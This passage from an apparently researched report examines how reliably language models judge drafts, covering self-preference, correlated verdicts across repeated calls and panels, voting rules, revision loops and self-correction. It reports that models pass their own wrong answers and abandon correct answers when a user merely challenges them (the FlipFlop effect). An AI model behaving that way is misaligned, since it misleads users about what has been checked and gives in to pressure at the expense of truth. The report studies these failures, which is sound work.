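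Song also used fresh sessions to check the paper itself. One session found 15 errors, including two places where numbers in the abstract contradicted the tables. Another session, which concentrated on the references, found invented or wrong author names in 7 of the 15 entries, all of which the previous reviewer had missed. Even then, the first version attributed two figures to Tsui that do not appear in Tsui's paper. A reviewer can spot contradictory numbers by reading the draft closely, but to find a false citation it has to know the cited work or be able to look it up.

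### Mistakes a fresh context leaves in place

The planted mistakes in Tsui's experiment were mostly ones that the models could recognise in someone else's work. The second part of the experiment had a far less encouraging result. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made themselves, in mathematics and in factual answers, and showed each model its own mistakes in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them, depending on the model and the set of questions. Leaving out the two hardest groups of mathematics problems raised the range to 10.5–12.5%.

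The model could have corrected at least those few mistakes in its own reply. The other nine-tenths went uncorrected even when the model had no reason to treat them as its own. Tsui does not attribute all of them to missing knowledge, since a model may know enough to correct a mistake and still overlook it. Some of the models might also have doubted an answer that they could not correct, which would be enough for a judge. But the result suggests that moving the draft to a new conversation helps small models catch only a small part of what they would otherwise miss.

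Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text like its own, also persists in a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues distinguish it from self-attribution, in which the judge's assessment of the same text depends on where the text appears in the conversation. Self-preference depends on features of the text, which don't change when the text moves to a new context. Earlier research they cite found that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and linked this to a preference for it. Other researchers traced the preference to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text they can easily predict, which includes their own.

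A strong model may favour its own answers because they are better, so self-preference isn't always an error. It becomes a problem for a pass/fail check when the model favours its own answer and that answer is wrong.

### Verifiers from the same family and from others

Lu and colleagues compared self-verification with verification by other models, using 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. A judge received a problem and a proposed answer, then wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The answer came from the judge itself, another model in its family (such as a smaller Llama) or a model in a different family.

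Verifier gain, the improvement in accuracy from keeping only the passed answers, was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other model families. As models became better at solving problems, they passed more of their own wrong answers but slightly fewer of those from other families. Training for reasoning raised the average accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35.4%, but it also made them pass a higher share of their own wrong answers. Their verifier gain fell on their own answers and rose on those from other families.

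How similarly two models solve problems seems to matter, as well as whether they belong to the same family. Lu and colleagues converted the written solutions of 12 models into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how close each pair of models was. The closer the judge was to the model it was judging, the more wrong answers it passed, both within families and across them. A model from a different company can therefore be a poor choice of judge if it tends to solve problems in the same way as the model that wrote the draft. The measure doesn't show whether the judge was responding to a familiar style or sharing a mistaken belief.

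The gains were larger on mathematics and logic than on factual knowledge. A judge can check a completed Sudoku grid without being able to solve the puzzle, because it only has to confirm that no number repeats in any row, column or box and that the grid matches the original clues. But it needs the same fact the drafter needed to check which of four chemicals has a certain property. A judge that lacks the fact is likely to pass the drafter's mistake. Even on mathematics and logic, though, models gained little from checking their own answers.

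The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of outside judges for strong models. A strong model that checks its own work sees mostly correct drafts, while the drafts it checks from other families include many by weaker models. The invented judge from earlier, with *T* at 90% and *F* at 40%, adds 5 points when 90% of drafts are correct but 19 points when half are. Some of the extra gain from judging other families' drafts may therefore come from the smaller share of correct drafts among them.

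The rise in *F* is better evidence, because *F* doesn't depend on how many drafts are correct. But *F* could also rise because a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtle enough to fool any judge. To separate that effect from self-verification, every judge has to examine every model's mistakes.

### Wrong answers about medical images

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, ran that comparison on medical images. Their audit, VeriMap, covered six small open models that accept images and text, and five question sets about scans and tissue samples. Each model answered the questions, then received each image, question and answer in a fresh context and judged whether the answer was correct.

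On average, the models passed 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The separate results for the five collections give a slightly higher *F*, about 73%, and imply that the models passed about 84% of their right answers. The models had answered about 41% of the questions correctly. At these rates, a pass raises the chance that an answer is right from about 41% to only about 45%.

To test whether the six models were especially lenient towards their own mistakes, Jin and colleagues gave each one wrong answers from all six without saying which model had written them. They used a statistical model to adjust for some judges passing more answers overall and some models making mistakes that were more convincing to every judge. After this adjustment, the odds of a pass were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high, depending on the judge, when the wrong answer was the judge's own.

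Those factors multiply the odds of a pass, so they look larger than the change in the pass rate. If a judge passes 60% of another model's wrong answers, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 2.32 gives a pass rate of 78% for the judge's own wrong answers, and multiplying them by 8.53 gives 93%.

Self-attribution can't easily explain this, because the judges saw each answer in a fresh context with no author's name. They could still have favoured familiar wording. But when Jin and colleagues re-asked questions that a model had answered wrongly, without showing it the first answer, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the mistake or were compatible with it. The model had no earlier answer to recognise, so it must have reached the same wrong conclusion from the image and the question.

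A common way to check a model is to have it answer a question twice and compare the results, but this works poorly when mistakes repeat this often. On all five collections, when the model's first answer was passed because the second agreed with it, even more wrong answers got through than when the model was asked directly for a judgement.

The judges also made little use of the details in the image. Jin and colleagues replaced each picture with the most similar one from the same collection and type of question, then asked for the verdict again. The judges still passed 66.4% of the wrong answers they had passed before, and 70.4% of the right ones. These rates alone prove little, because some answers would be right for both pictures. But if the judges had passed the right answers because of specific details in the original image, the swap should have removed a larger share of those passes than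 of the passes for wrong answers, and it removed a slightly smaller share.

### What five rounds of feedback did

A revision loop can make a shared mistake harder to remove. Jin and colleagues sent the judge's verdict and explanation back to the answering model for five rounds. Depending on the collection, 66.9% to 96.0% of the answers that began wrong were still wrong at the end but approved by the judge. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them.

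Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the loop must have introduced more errors than it corrected. The feedback helps explain why so few wrong answers changed. After a false pass, the next prompt contains the wrong answer, a statement that it is correct and an argument for it, which together reinforce the model's existing error. Stopping at the first pass would save compute but still release many of the same wrong answers.

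These rates probably overstate the problem for other kinds of question. In a smaller comparison of five models, the false-pass rate was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on everyday ones. As a fix, Jin and colleagues propose giving the judge a specific visual detail to check instead of another chance to answer the question.

### Models that check themselves while drafting

Most of this evidence comes from open models, many of them small. Larger models know more, so they should have fewer knowledge gaps for a judge to share. Many current models are also reasoning models, which often reconsider their steps as they work through a problem. Tsui found little or no blind spot in such models. Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the mistakes in its own reply with reasoning turned off and 89% with it on.

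Lu and colleagues searched drafts for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". They found them in 96% of drafts by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of drafts by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Such phrases don't prove that a model checked anything. The newer models gained almost nothing from judging their own drafts afterwards, and Lu and colleagues suggest this is because the models had already done much of that checking while writing.

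In an invented example, a model produces 100 wrong drafts, of which 60 contain slips and 40 rest on false beliefs. Used as a judge in a fresh context, it rejects 90% of the drafts with slips and 10% of those with false beliefs. That is 58 of the 100 drafts, so *F* is 42%. If the model instead corrects 50 of the slips while drafting, 50 wrong drafts remain, 10 with slips and 40 with false beliefs. The judge rejects 13 of them, and *F* rises to 74%, although the judge's rejection rate for each type of error is unchanged.

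The user is better off in the second case, because 37 wrong drafts pass instead of 42 and 50 more drafts are correct. But the separate judging call now contributes much less, and the remaining false passes come almost entirely from false beliefs. Running the same judge in a new conversation would prevent few of them.

A model that checks its work while drafting isn't guaranteed to judge the finished draft fairly. The patch study included reasoning models and still found self-attribution. These results are compatible, because a model can learn to check its steps before it commits to an answer and still judge that answer too leniently afterwards.

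There is less evidence on the strongest recent models. Song's experiment tested Claude Opus 4.6 on planted errors, so it can't show whether the model, as judge, would miss errors that come from its own false beliefs. In the debate study, Claude Opus 4.5 passed about 40% of the wrong puzzle answers from its successor, Opus 4.6, when it saw only the answers. No judge from another company assessed the same answers, so the study can't show how much the relationship between the two models mattered.

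The Olympiad pipeline, in which one model wrote, judged and revised each proof, is the most favourable case for self-verification. Checking a proof is often easier than finding one, so a model may catch mistakes in its own argument that it could not avoid while writing. It lacks this advantage when it judges a factual brief with only the draft to work from, because it has to check the claims against the same learned information it used to write them.

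## Asking the judge again, or asking several judges

If a single verdict lets through too many wrong drafts, a developer can collect several, from the same judge or from different ones. A model's output is partly random, so a judge that passes a draft on one call may fail it on the next, and a different model may catch an error the first one missed. The developer then needs a rule for combining the verdicts. The benefit of the extra calls depends on that rule and on how often the judges miss the same errors.

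### Majority, unanimity and veto

Under a majority rule, a draft passes if more than half of the verdicts are passes. Under a unanimous rule, one fail rejects it. A veto rule rejects a draft that receives some other set number of fails, usually a minority of the verdicts.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct drafts (*T*) and 30% of wrong ones (*F*), and its verdicts on a draft are independent, like repeated tosses of a weighted coin. A wrong draft passes five times in a row with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. For the other rules, the chance of at least *m* passes in *n* calls is

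$$\sum_{j=m}^{n}\binom{n}{j}q^{j}(1-q)^{n-j}$$

where *q* is 0.9 for a correct draft and 0.3 for a wrong one. With five calls, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | *T* | *F* | Precision of a pass at a base rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict only | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Majority (three passes needed) | 99% | 16% | 86% |
| Veto by two (four passes needed) | 92% | 3.1% | 97% |
| Unanimous (five passes needed) | 59% | 0.24% | 99.6% |

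The majority rule improves both rates here because the judge is usually right about both kinds of draft. If the verdicts are independent, the rule moves each rate away from 50%, so when a judge is lenient enough to pass more than half of wrong drafts, the rule passes even more of them. If *F* is 75%, a majority of five passes 90% of wrong drafts.

The unanimous rule always lowers *F*, but it lowers *T* too. In the table, it rejects 41% of correct drafts, compared with 10% for one verdict. At a base rate of 50%, the pipeline would need an average of 3.4 drafts per accepted draft, up from 1.7. The veto by two achieves most of the reduction in *F* and rejects almost no extra correct drafts, but only if the verdicts are independent.

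Since each pass multiplies the odds that a draft is right by *T*/*F*, five independent passes at a factor of 3 multiply them by 243. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this rule under the assumption that the verifier's errors are independent of the drafter's, given whether the draft is right. Repeated calls must also be independent of one another, which is unlikely when the same model reads the same text each time. If the judge mistakes a wrong date for a correct one, it will probably pass the draft on every call.

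### When the same wrong drafts keep passing

To allow for this, we can give each wrong draft its own chance of passing, while keeping the average at 30%. Drafts with obvious slips rarely pass, while those with convincing mistakes nearly always do. In the extreme case, 30% of wrong drafts always pass and the rest never do, so five calls give the same result as one.

The beta distribution, a standard way to describe how a probability varies from item to item, covers the range between that extreme and full independence. Its spread depends on *ρ*, the correlation between two verdicts on the same draft, which runs from 0 for independent verdicts to 1 for identical ones. With *s* = 1/*ρ* − 1, the chance that a wrong draft passes *k* calls in a row is

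$$P(k\text{ passes})=\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{Fs+j}{s+j}$$

When *ρ* is 0.5, *s* is 1, and for five calls this gives

$$\frac{0.3}{1}\times\frac{1.3}{2}\times\frac{2.3}{3}\times\frac{3.3}{4}\times\frac{4.3}{5}=0.106$$

Each fraction is the chance that a wrong draft passes a call, given that it passed all the earlier ones. This chance rises from 30% on the first call to 65% on the second and 86% on the fifth, because most of the wrong drafts left by then are ones the judge nearly always passes. About 10.6% of wrong drafts pass all five calls, roughly 44 times as many as if the verdicts were independent.

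Clustering raises the share of correct drafts that pass all five calls from 59% to 79%, if their verdicts have the same correlation. The next table applies the unanimous rule at several correlations.

| Correlation between verdicts | Correct drafts that pass five times | Wrong drafts that pass five times | Precision at a base rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 0.24% | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 2.7% | 96% |
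| 0.5 | 79% | 10.6% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 17.7% | 83% |
| 0.95 | 89% | 27.8% | 76% |

More calls don't help much when verdicts are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, requiring ten passes instead of five lowers *F* only from 10.6% to 6.6%, and it lowers *T* by another 5 points. The other rules also lose most of their advantage. A majority of five has an *F* of 28%, barely better than a single verdict, and a veto by two has an *F* of 19%.

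A majority vote can make a pass less reliable than a single verdict, even when the single verdict's *F* is below 50%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example in which 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of passing on any one call, and the other 40% have a 5% chance. A single call passes 47% of wrong answers. With enough calls, the majority passes nearly every answer in the first group and almost none in the second, so *F* rises to 60%. *T* stays at 90% because the judge passes the same 90% of correct answers on every call. At a base rate of 40%, precision falls from 56% to 50%. Requiring an answer to pass all five of five calls to the same judge would instead cut *F* to 14% and raise precision to 81%.

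### How closely repeated verdicts agree

Real correlations can be higher than 0.5. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked judges which of two answers was better, then took a majority vote over several calls to the same judge. They set the models to vary their output more than usual, which should make repeated calls more likely to differ. On LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges, the correlation between errors on repeated calls was still 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

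Bigger juries therefore changed accuracy very little. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This example is a poor test of voting, because adding independent votes from a judge that is wrong more often than right should make the majority less accurate. Across all the single-model juries, which are more informative, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 points on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons. The beta formula was typically off by less than one point and never by more than two.

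That supports using the formula for the five-pass calculation, with some reservations. Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation from the same votes that they then used the formula to predict, which accounts for some of the close fit. They also studied majority votes on preferences, whereas the calculation for a gate needs separate correlations for correct and wrong drafts.

Judges of mathematical proofs also tend to repeat their verdicts. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) measured how often all verdicts on a proof agreed as the number of calls rose from one to seven. For two open models, unanimous agreement declined only slowly. This consistency makes the judge more predictable, but later calls mostly repeat the earlier verdicts, including the wrong ones.

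### Panels of different models

Asking several models that solve problems differently should help, because the comparison of model families showed that a judge tends to be more lenient towards answers from models that solve problems as it does. But they can still share mistakes.

A common measure of how much they share is the panel's effective size, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information. For *n* judges with an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, it is

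$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation (*ρ*) of 0.39 among nine judges, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. If the correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could never raise this effective size above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have led to fewer than one such item. In just over half of these 51 cases, the judges wrongly chose "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of items.

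*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for ten open models, with an effective size of 3.51, so even a unanimous verdict is equivalent to only about three and a half independent votes. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. On one dataset, judges from the same family made noticeably more similar errors, but the panel of ten was still equivalent to only 3.36 independent judges.

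Effective size measures how much information the average vote carries, so it doesn't directly give the chance that every judge passes a wrong draft. That chance depends on how many drafts contain mistakes that every judge misses.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked at whether judges with very different designs make the same mistakes. Two of their judges, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing out reasoning. The other three, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, are language models that reason before answering. All five were given the same criteria for essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

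The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer. The researchers estimated that independent errors would match 50.3% of the time, based on how often each model gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human rating. For the Decider's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 86.5% of the time, against an expected 47.9%. Larger models from the same three companies matched 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

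An "error" here means a disagreement with the human rating. Among items that several people rated, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. The 96% figure may therefore overstate how often these models would share a mistake about a clear fact. But some shared errors were on items where the raters agreed, so disputed ratings can't explain all of them.

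Combining the judges brought little benefit. A jury's median verdict was never significantly more accurate than its best member's verdict. The researchers also tested cascades, which keep the decision model's verdict when its confidence is high and send the remaining items to a language model. With these three language models as the fallback, cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the confidence threshold was chosen on the test items. A cascade gains accuracy only when the first judge is confidently right about an item the fallback would get wrong, and there were few such items when Jev went first.

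In the main comparison, a cascade that started with Jev matched the best language model on seven of the nine sets of ratings for less than half the cost. That saving is a good reason to use a cascade, but it doesn't make a pass any stronger as evidence.

### A veto by four judges out of fourteen

In the Singapore study of feedback on student programs, the 14 judges were both lenient and alike. Requiring a majority of passes made the panel no stricter than a typical member. The panel caught only 19.2% of the invalid items, so *F* was about 81%.

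Jain and colleagues got a better result by rejecting any item that at least four judges called invalid. This minority veto caught 30.9% of invalid items and still passed 95.5% of valid ones. In 1,000 items with the study's mix of valid and invalid feedback, it would catch about 23 of the 75 invalid items and reject about 42 of the 925 valid ones. Valid items would make up 94.5% of those that passed, up from 92.5% before the check.

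Independent judges would have done much better under the same rule. If each of 14 judges had a 25% chance of catching an invalid item, at least four would catch it 48% of the time. If each also wrongly rejected 4% of valid items, the veto would reject only about 0.2% of them, not 4.5%. But independence would have made majority voting worse. With judges this lenient, an independent majority would have caught only about 4% of the invalid items, compared with the observed 19.2%.

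Lowering the threshold to a single fail would catch more errors but reject many more valid items. Only about 58% of the valid items passed with all 14 judges, so this rule would reject roughly two-fifths of the good feedback, although some of these rejections would come from missing verdicts rather than real objections. It would also still miss the invalid items that every judge passed.

Missing verdicts were a problem for the majority rule too. About 9.7% of the judges' outputs lacked a usable label, often because the judge had misquoted the feedback or its line number. The researchers used the majority rule and the minority veto to estimate the share of valid feedback from six models, then compared the estimates with human labels. The majority rule's largest error was 14.8 percentage points, which fell to 4.8 after they repaired many of the missing labels. The minority veto's largest error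 was 2.8 points, and missing labels barely affected it because it counts only explicit objections. The researchers used the human labels to choose the veto's threshold of four objections, so another task could need a different number.

They then tried to correct the estimates directly. If a judge passes a share *P* of everything a drafting model produces, rearranging the earlier formula for the pass rate gives the share *a* that is valid:

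$$a=\frac{P-F}{T-F}$$

If a judge with *T* = 0.96 and *F* = 0.75 passes 94% of a model's feedback, the formula gives an *a* of about 90%. If it passes 93%, the estimate drops to 86%. Because *T* and *F* are so close, an error of one point in *P* moves the estimate by almost five points.

To make the estimate more stable, Jain and colleagues fitted all 14 drafting models and all 14 judges at once. Their regression used 196 observed pass rates to estimate 42 unknowns: a base rate for each drafting model, and a *T* and an *F* for each judge. Human labels for some of the drafting models kept the regression from treating the judges' lenient verdicts as accurate. With no labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one drafting model, the regression matched the best veto rule, and with labels for five, its largest error fell to 1.2 points.

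This is a strong result for measuring a drafting model, but a gate can't use it to identify which drafts are wrong. It also requires human labelling, which took about 200 hours for the output of five models. It assumes that each judge has the same *T* and *F* for every drafting model. If a new model makes subtler mistakes, the judges' true *F* will be higher than the regression assumes, and the regression will overestimate that model's quality.

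### Five passes for an Olympiad proof

Huang and Yang used the unanimous rule in a longer pipeline for writing Olympiad proofs. The pipeline first asks a model for a rigorous solution, then asks it to review and improve its own work before any judging. The second call gives the model more tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) to reason with. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it almost always used them all on the first attempt. Huang and Yang sampled some first attempts and found their quality "pretty low".

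The same model then judges the proof and lists its findings in a bug report. In an optional step, another call reviews the report and deletes complaints that seem mistaken. The model then revises its proof in response to the report. If it rejects a complaint, it can keep the argument and rewrite the passage more clearly. The revised proof goes back to the judge, and the cycle repeats.

The pipeline accepts a proof only when it passes the judge five times, and abandons one that keeps producing critical errors or major gaps. Reviewing the bug report helps offset this strictness, because otherwise one mistaken complaint could send a correct proof back for revision. But the review could also delete a genuine error from the report, and Huang and Yang did not measure how often either happens.

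Huang and Yang's pipeline solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems with each of its three models. When the models picked the best of 32 attempts without the pipeline, GPT-5 scored 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok-4 21.4%. MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had human graders score those baselines. Huang and Yang offer the published proofs as the main evidence for their own result.

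Their first solutions to two of the problems used hints, such as a suggestion to try induction, but later runs solved both without hints, with more computation. All three models failed on the sixth problem, which involves covering a grid with rectangular tiles. Gemini's proof assumed that every tile lay entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares, but one tile can cross between those regions.

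MathArena also ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students. The pipeline scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human participants, while the model alone scored 57.7% and would have ranked 92nd. This is good evidence that the pipeline can produce much better proofs than its underlying model.

The result is weaker evidence about the five verdicts, because the pipeline also adds a second attempt, revision and many parallel runs. The 32-attempt baseline used a lot of computation too, but it never revised a solution. To isolate the judge's contribution, someone would have to run a version without the judge on the same amount of computation, or have people grade both the accepted and the rejected proofs. Huang and Yang believe that a few more calls would very likely catch a critical error that one call had missed, which would be true if misses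 were mostly random. They have no figures for the judge's error rates or for the correlation between its verdicts.

A later independent test gives some indication. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran the same code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems that require full proofs. Human experts graded each proof from 0 to 7. The table shows the points earned as a share of the maximum.

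| Problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Basic set (30) | 55.2% | 69.5% |
| Advanced set (30) | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Advanced: new problems (18) | 15.9% | 17.5% |
| Advanced: reworked from the 2024 Olympiad (6) | 7.1% | 19.1% |
| Advanced: from the 2025 US Olympiad (6) | 33.3% | 52.4% |

The pipeline improved every score, but the gain on the 18 new problems was only 2 points out of 126. The larger gains came on problems from existing competitions. Luong and colleagues suggest that gaps like this may mean some systems are overfitted (too closely adapted to familiar problems).

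The grades also limit how high the precision of five passes could be. The code ran up to 100 times on each problem and returned a proof only after it had passed five times in a row. It returned nothing for two of the advanced problems, so the human graders saw 28 accepted proofs. A score of 24.8% is 52 points out of 210. At 7 points each, at most seven of the 28 proofs could have earned full marks, a precision of at most 25%. Counting a score of 6, which the grading scale describes as almost correct, would raise that limit to only 8 of 28. On the basic set, at most 20 of the 30 accepted proofs could have earned full marks.

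As with the Erdős proofs, this low precision could reflect a low base rate rather than a lenient judge. The search also gave wrong proofs many chances to be accepted. In the earlier example with *F* = 0.30 and independent verdicts, a wrong draft has only a 0.24% chance of passing five times, but the chance that at least one of 100 wrong drafts does so is 22%. At a correlation of 0.5, 10.6% of wrong drafts pass five times, so at least one of the 100 would almost certainly pass.

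Other work gives developers more control over this kind of gate. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) varies the number of judging runs and rejects a proof if any run reports an error. Adding runs can catch more flawed proofs but can also reject more correct ones, so the developer can choose the number that suits the task. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) has the judge check the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, stopping as soon as it finds an error. Three rounds take at most seven checks. Of the three methods the paper compares, this one was the most efficient and had the highest potential performance. A judge may notice a bad step in a short passage even if it would miss that step in five readings of the full proof.

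## What the finalising call does to the answer

A verdict from one judge or several applies to the draft they read, but the user receives the text the finaliser writes afterwards. If the draft passed, the finaliser may copy it unchanged or polish its wording and layout. If it failed, the finaliser may repair it using the critique. In a pipeline with several drafts, the finaliser may merge them into one answer.

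The verdict applies to the released text only if that text is an exact copy of the draft. Suppose a judge passes a brief that says a drug reduced deaths among patients over 65, and the finaliser shortens this to "the drug reduced deaths". The new sentence makes a broader claim, which no judge has checked. An ordinary program can copy a passed draft exactly, so the pipeline needs a model at this stage only if the text has to change.

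Polishing raises the error rate by the largest factor when passed drafts are almost always correct. If 99% of passed drafts are correct and polishing spoils 2% of those, the share of wrong answers triples from 1% to about 3%. To catch these errors, the pipeline can send the judge both the passed draft and the polished text. This should be easier than the first check, because the judge only has to check whether the meaning has changed.

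### The accounting for one revision

Let *r* be the chance that revision repairs a wrong draft, and *h* the chance that it spoils a right one. If the pipeline releases passed drafts unchanged and revises failed drafts once, the share of correct answers after revision is

$$a' = a\,[1-(1-T)h] + (1-a)(1-F)\,r$$

The first term counts right drafts that stay right, and the second counts wrong drafts that the judge catches and the finaliser repairs.

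Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 drafts with a base rate of 80% and uses the lenient judge from earlier (*T* = 0.96, *F* = 0.75), with *r* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.2. The judge wrongly fails 32 of the 800 right drafts, and revision spoils about 6 of them. The judge catches 50 of the 200 wrong drafts, and revision repairs 25. Accuracy rises from 80% to 81.9%. If the pipeline revised every draft, it would repair 100 and spoil 160, and accuracy would fall to 74%.

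The 81.9% is an average over two groups. About 84% of the passed drafts are right, but only 62% of the revised ones are. Someone who receives both with the same "checked" label can't tell them apart.

Revising only the failed drafts raises accuracy when *r*/*h* is greater than the odds that a failed draft is right, which here are 32 to 50, or 0.64. Revising every draft raises accuracy only when *r*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 4 at this base rate. The finaliser in the example has a ratio of 2.5, so it raises accuracy if it revises only failed drafts but lowers it if it revises every draft.

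A judge whose passes are very reliable can still be a poor way to decide which drafts to revise. GPT-4o, with the prompt that asked for an explanation and a fix, passed 27% of correct HumanEval programs and none of the buggy ones. With the same base rate, *r* and *h* as above, that judge would lower accuracy to 78.3%, because it would send nearly three-quarters of the correct drafts to a finaliser that spoils a fifth of the correct drafts it receives. With the shortest prompt (*T* = 74%, *F* = 2%), accuracy would rise to 85.6%. These figures assume that *h* doesn't depend on the critique, but a detailed, mistaken complaint may well spoil more correct drafts than a vague request to look again.

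### Revision without outside information

In 2023, Huang and colleagues examined why some earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Some of those studies used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised a right answer. In the formula, this is a perfect judge, with *T* at 1 and *F* at 0, and *h* has no effect. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision, first using the correct answers to decide when to stop and then without them.

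| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping once correct | Revised twice without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, questions that combine several facts | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

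The GPT-4 rows come from only 100 or 200 questions each, so the smaller differences could be chance. GPT-3.5's drop on the common-sense questions is too large to be chance. Those questions are multiple-choice, and the wrong options often look relevant. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to find problems pushed it towards a different option, whether or not its first choice was right.

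Some apparent gains from revision came from fuller instructions rather than correction. In one task from the Self-Refine study, a model had to write text that included a long list of concepts. When Huang and colleagues reran it, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the feedback prompt stated the requirements more fully than the first prompt had. When they put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before revision and 75.1% after it. Comparing a pipeline with a single call is therefore fair only if the single call gets the same instructions.

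*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measured how readily models abandon an answer when a user challenges it without giving evidence. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks and then received one of five challenges. On average they changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points. The paper calls this the FlipFlop effect. The drop in accuracy varied widely with the wording of the challenge, averaging 7 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 23 after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

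Accuracy fell even though every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. About 88% of its first answers were right, so out of 100 answers it changed about nine right ones and fewer than four wrong ones. When a critic wrongly fails a right answer, the finaliser is in much the same position, except that the critic also gives it an argument.

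### Newer models asked to look again

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, ran a similar test on newer models, using 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested ordinary revision, in which a model reviews and rewrites its own answer without outside information or any claim that the answer is wrong. Their tasks included SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions) and BBEH (a collection of hard reasoning problems). Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, also tested ordinary revision, on 29 open models, some of them reasoning models. The rates below are calculated from the papers' published counts and percentages.

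| Model and task | Source | Right at first | *h* | *r* | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, "Are you sure?" | Saadat and Nemzer | 66.5% | 54% | 9% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Are you sure?" | Saadat and Nemzer | 65.5% | 7% | 14% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, "You are wrong!" | Saadat and Nemzer | 65.5% | 71% | 16% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, "Are you sure?" | Saadat and Nemzer | 84.5% | 1% | 23% | 87% |
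| Gemini 3 Pro, "You are wrong!" | Saadat and Nemzer | 84.5% | 8% | 35% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | Stav and colleagues | 76% | 0% | 74% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | Stav and colleagues | 35% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | Stav and colleagues | 84% | 3% | 25% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, grade-school maths | Zhang | 80% | 4% | 48% | 86% |

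The claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper, that models cannot self-correct reasoning yet, is now too sweeping. On SAT, revision improved the results of all five models that Stav and colleagues tested, and it turned at most 2.1% of all answers from correct to incorrect. A model can check a proposed SAT solution by substituting the values, so it has a reliable way to tell whether its answer needs changing. On BBEH, the gains were larger for problem types that two judge models had rated as easier to check. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with other uses of the extra computation, such as voting over several answers.

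A high *h* doesn't always mean the model revised badly. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% right at first and 13.5% right after revision, but only 2.5% right both times. Many of its right answers were probably guesses, and guessing again will often turn a right answer into a wrong one.

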